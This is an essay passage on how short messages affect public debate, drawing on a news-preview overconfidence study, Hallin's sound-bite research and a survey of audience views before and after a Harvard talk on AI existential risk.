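Short messages might do more damage if readers believe they have learned the whole story. *A Little Bit of Knowledge* (Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux, 2019) tested this on 990 Americans. One group read a *Washington Post* article about a survey on genetically modified food. Another saw an imitation Facebook feed with four article previews, including one for that article. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered six factual questions and estimated how many they had got right.

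The preview contained the answers to three of the questions. Overconfidence is the number of questions people thought they had answered correctly minus the number they really had. The table shows overconfidence for a person with an average appetite for strong emotions, a trait the researchers call "need for affect".

| | Full article | Preview | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to those three questions | 2.21 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
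| Overconfidence, in questions out of six | About 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Preview readers learned a little, but the researchers emphasise that these readers overrated their knowledge. Compared with reading nothing, though, the preview slightly reduced overconfidence on average, and the full article eliminated it.

Among people who saw the preview, the most emotional readers, those with the greatest need for affect, overestimated their score by a whole question, while those with the least need for affect judged theirs accurately. This trait made no difference in the other two groups. Even the most emotional preview readers were therefore only about as overconfident as people who had read nothing.

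Whether a preview does harm depends on what someone would otherwise have read. A person who reads a headline about AI extinction instead of an article knows less and misjudges how much she knows. If she would otherwise have read nothing, she may be slightly better off. A frightening subject may also make everyone respond the way emotional people did in the study by Anspach and colleagues. That study used genetically modified food, a fairly mild topic, and measured a lasting trait, not the fear that a particular headline causes.

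### Shrinking sound bites

American television has a longer history of shrinking sound bites, the stretches of uninterrupted speech in news reports. Daniel Hallin, in *Sound Bite Democracy* (1992), found that candidates and other prominent people spoke for an average of 48.9 seconds at a time in coverage of the 1968 presidential campaign and 8.9 seconds in 1988. The average for ordinary voters fell from 13.6 seconds to 4.2. Kiku Adatto, in a paper also called *Sound Bite Democracy*, counted candidates' sound bites separately and got nearly the same result, a fall from 42.3 seconds to 9.8. Good Authority's *Image Bite News Is Displacing Sound Bite News* (2008) reports on a study by Erik Bucy and Maria Elizabeth Grabe, who found that sound bites had continued to shorten and had become rarer by 2004.

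Hallin thought television news had become better journalism in many ways, although people often cite these figures as proof that politics became more superficial. In 1968 reporters mostly let the candidates speak, and viewers gained little from hearing Richard Nixon talk about his Aunt Olive for 43 seconds. By 1988 reporters were checking candidates' claims and explaining how campaigns staged their pictures.

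Hallin mainly objected that shorter sound bites let journalists make the argument instead of candidates and voters. Viewers can follow and judge a candidate's reasoning when he speaks for a minute, but when he speaks for nine seconds, a journalist has to supply the rest of the story. Voters lost even more than candidates did. Their share of sound bites fell from over 20 percent in 1972 and 1976 to only 3 or 4 percent in 1984 and 1988, when they were used mostly to illustrate poll results. Hallin also thought that campaigns wrote more one-liners because producers broadcast them.

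Something similar happens when an editor takes a ten-second clip from a three-hour podcast about AI, but people can still listen to the whole podcast, while television viewers in 1988 mostly couldn't hear the full speeches. Hallin measured how long people spoke and didn't assess how well they argued in either year, so his view that something valuable disappeared is a judgement, though a well-informed one.

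### An hour at Harvard

If short messages are bad for debate, long ones should be better, and one study followed an audience through a long discussion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after.

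*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people gave the same answer both times. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimate.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
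|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had never heard of the subject. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it rose most, by 0.80, among those who knew only a little.

In their paper, Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. They may be right, but nobody tested what the audience had learned. The experiment on genetically modified food showed that people can think they know more than they do. A newcomer who leaves a talk more worried and more certain may have understood a good argument, or may just have been swayed by a persuasive speaker.

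The experts' answers don't settle this. Most of the experts may have kept their answers because they already knew the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that some of Kestin's objections mattered more to the experts, such as the point that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. With only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, chance is also a good explanation.

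The audience was also unusual. Before the event, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, which the paper discloses.

For a debate about length, the biggest gap is the lack of a second group that read only a slogan or a single sentence. If that group had become just as worried, the hour would have added little to the first group's fear, though it might still have added a lot to their understanding. Testing this would require asking both groups to explain why an AI might resist correction and what a sceptic would answer.

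### For and against brevity

Critics of short messages tend to think that shortening removes the reasons and the doubts. In their view, readers form firm opinions without seeing either, then argue with slogans and insults, and the subject becomes another fight between political camps.

The tweet-shortening experiment supports the first link, at least for ordinary tweets. The second has weaker support, because previews left most readers less overconfident than no information did. Evidence for the third is mixed, since users became slightly more civil but less empathetic after Twitter doubled its character limit. The last link is mostly a prediction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that the quality of discussion could fall if AI's existential risks became politicised or if people found it hard to state their views honestly, but it didn't blame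 brevity for either. Long texts can also divide people, as Marc Andreessen's manifesto did with the phrase "a form of murder".

Defenders of short messages argue that a slogan gets people's attention, some of them go on to read something longer, and those readers understand the argument better and improve the debate. There is decent evidence that short messages can get attention, although a resignation and a summer of incidents also helped Jacob Coxon's post. There is good evidence that people learn more from an article than from a preview. It is less clear how many people go from a slogan to something longer. MIRI built its plans on people doing this, but finds it hard to measure how many do. Anspach and colleagues cite an older finding that the average Facebook user opens only 7 percent of the political news stories in her feed.

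Even if only 7 percent of the people a slogan reaches go on to read an article, the number of readers can grow a lot. Suppose 1,000 people are discussing AI risk, and all of them have read a long article about it. A slogan then brings 100,000 more people into the discussion, and 7 percent of them open an article and read it. The number of people who have read an article rises from 1,000 to 8,000, but they now make up only about 8 percent of the discussion. Anyone who scored a random sample of posts would probably conclude that the debate had become much shallower.
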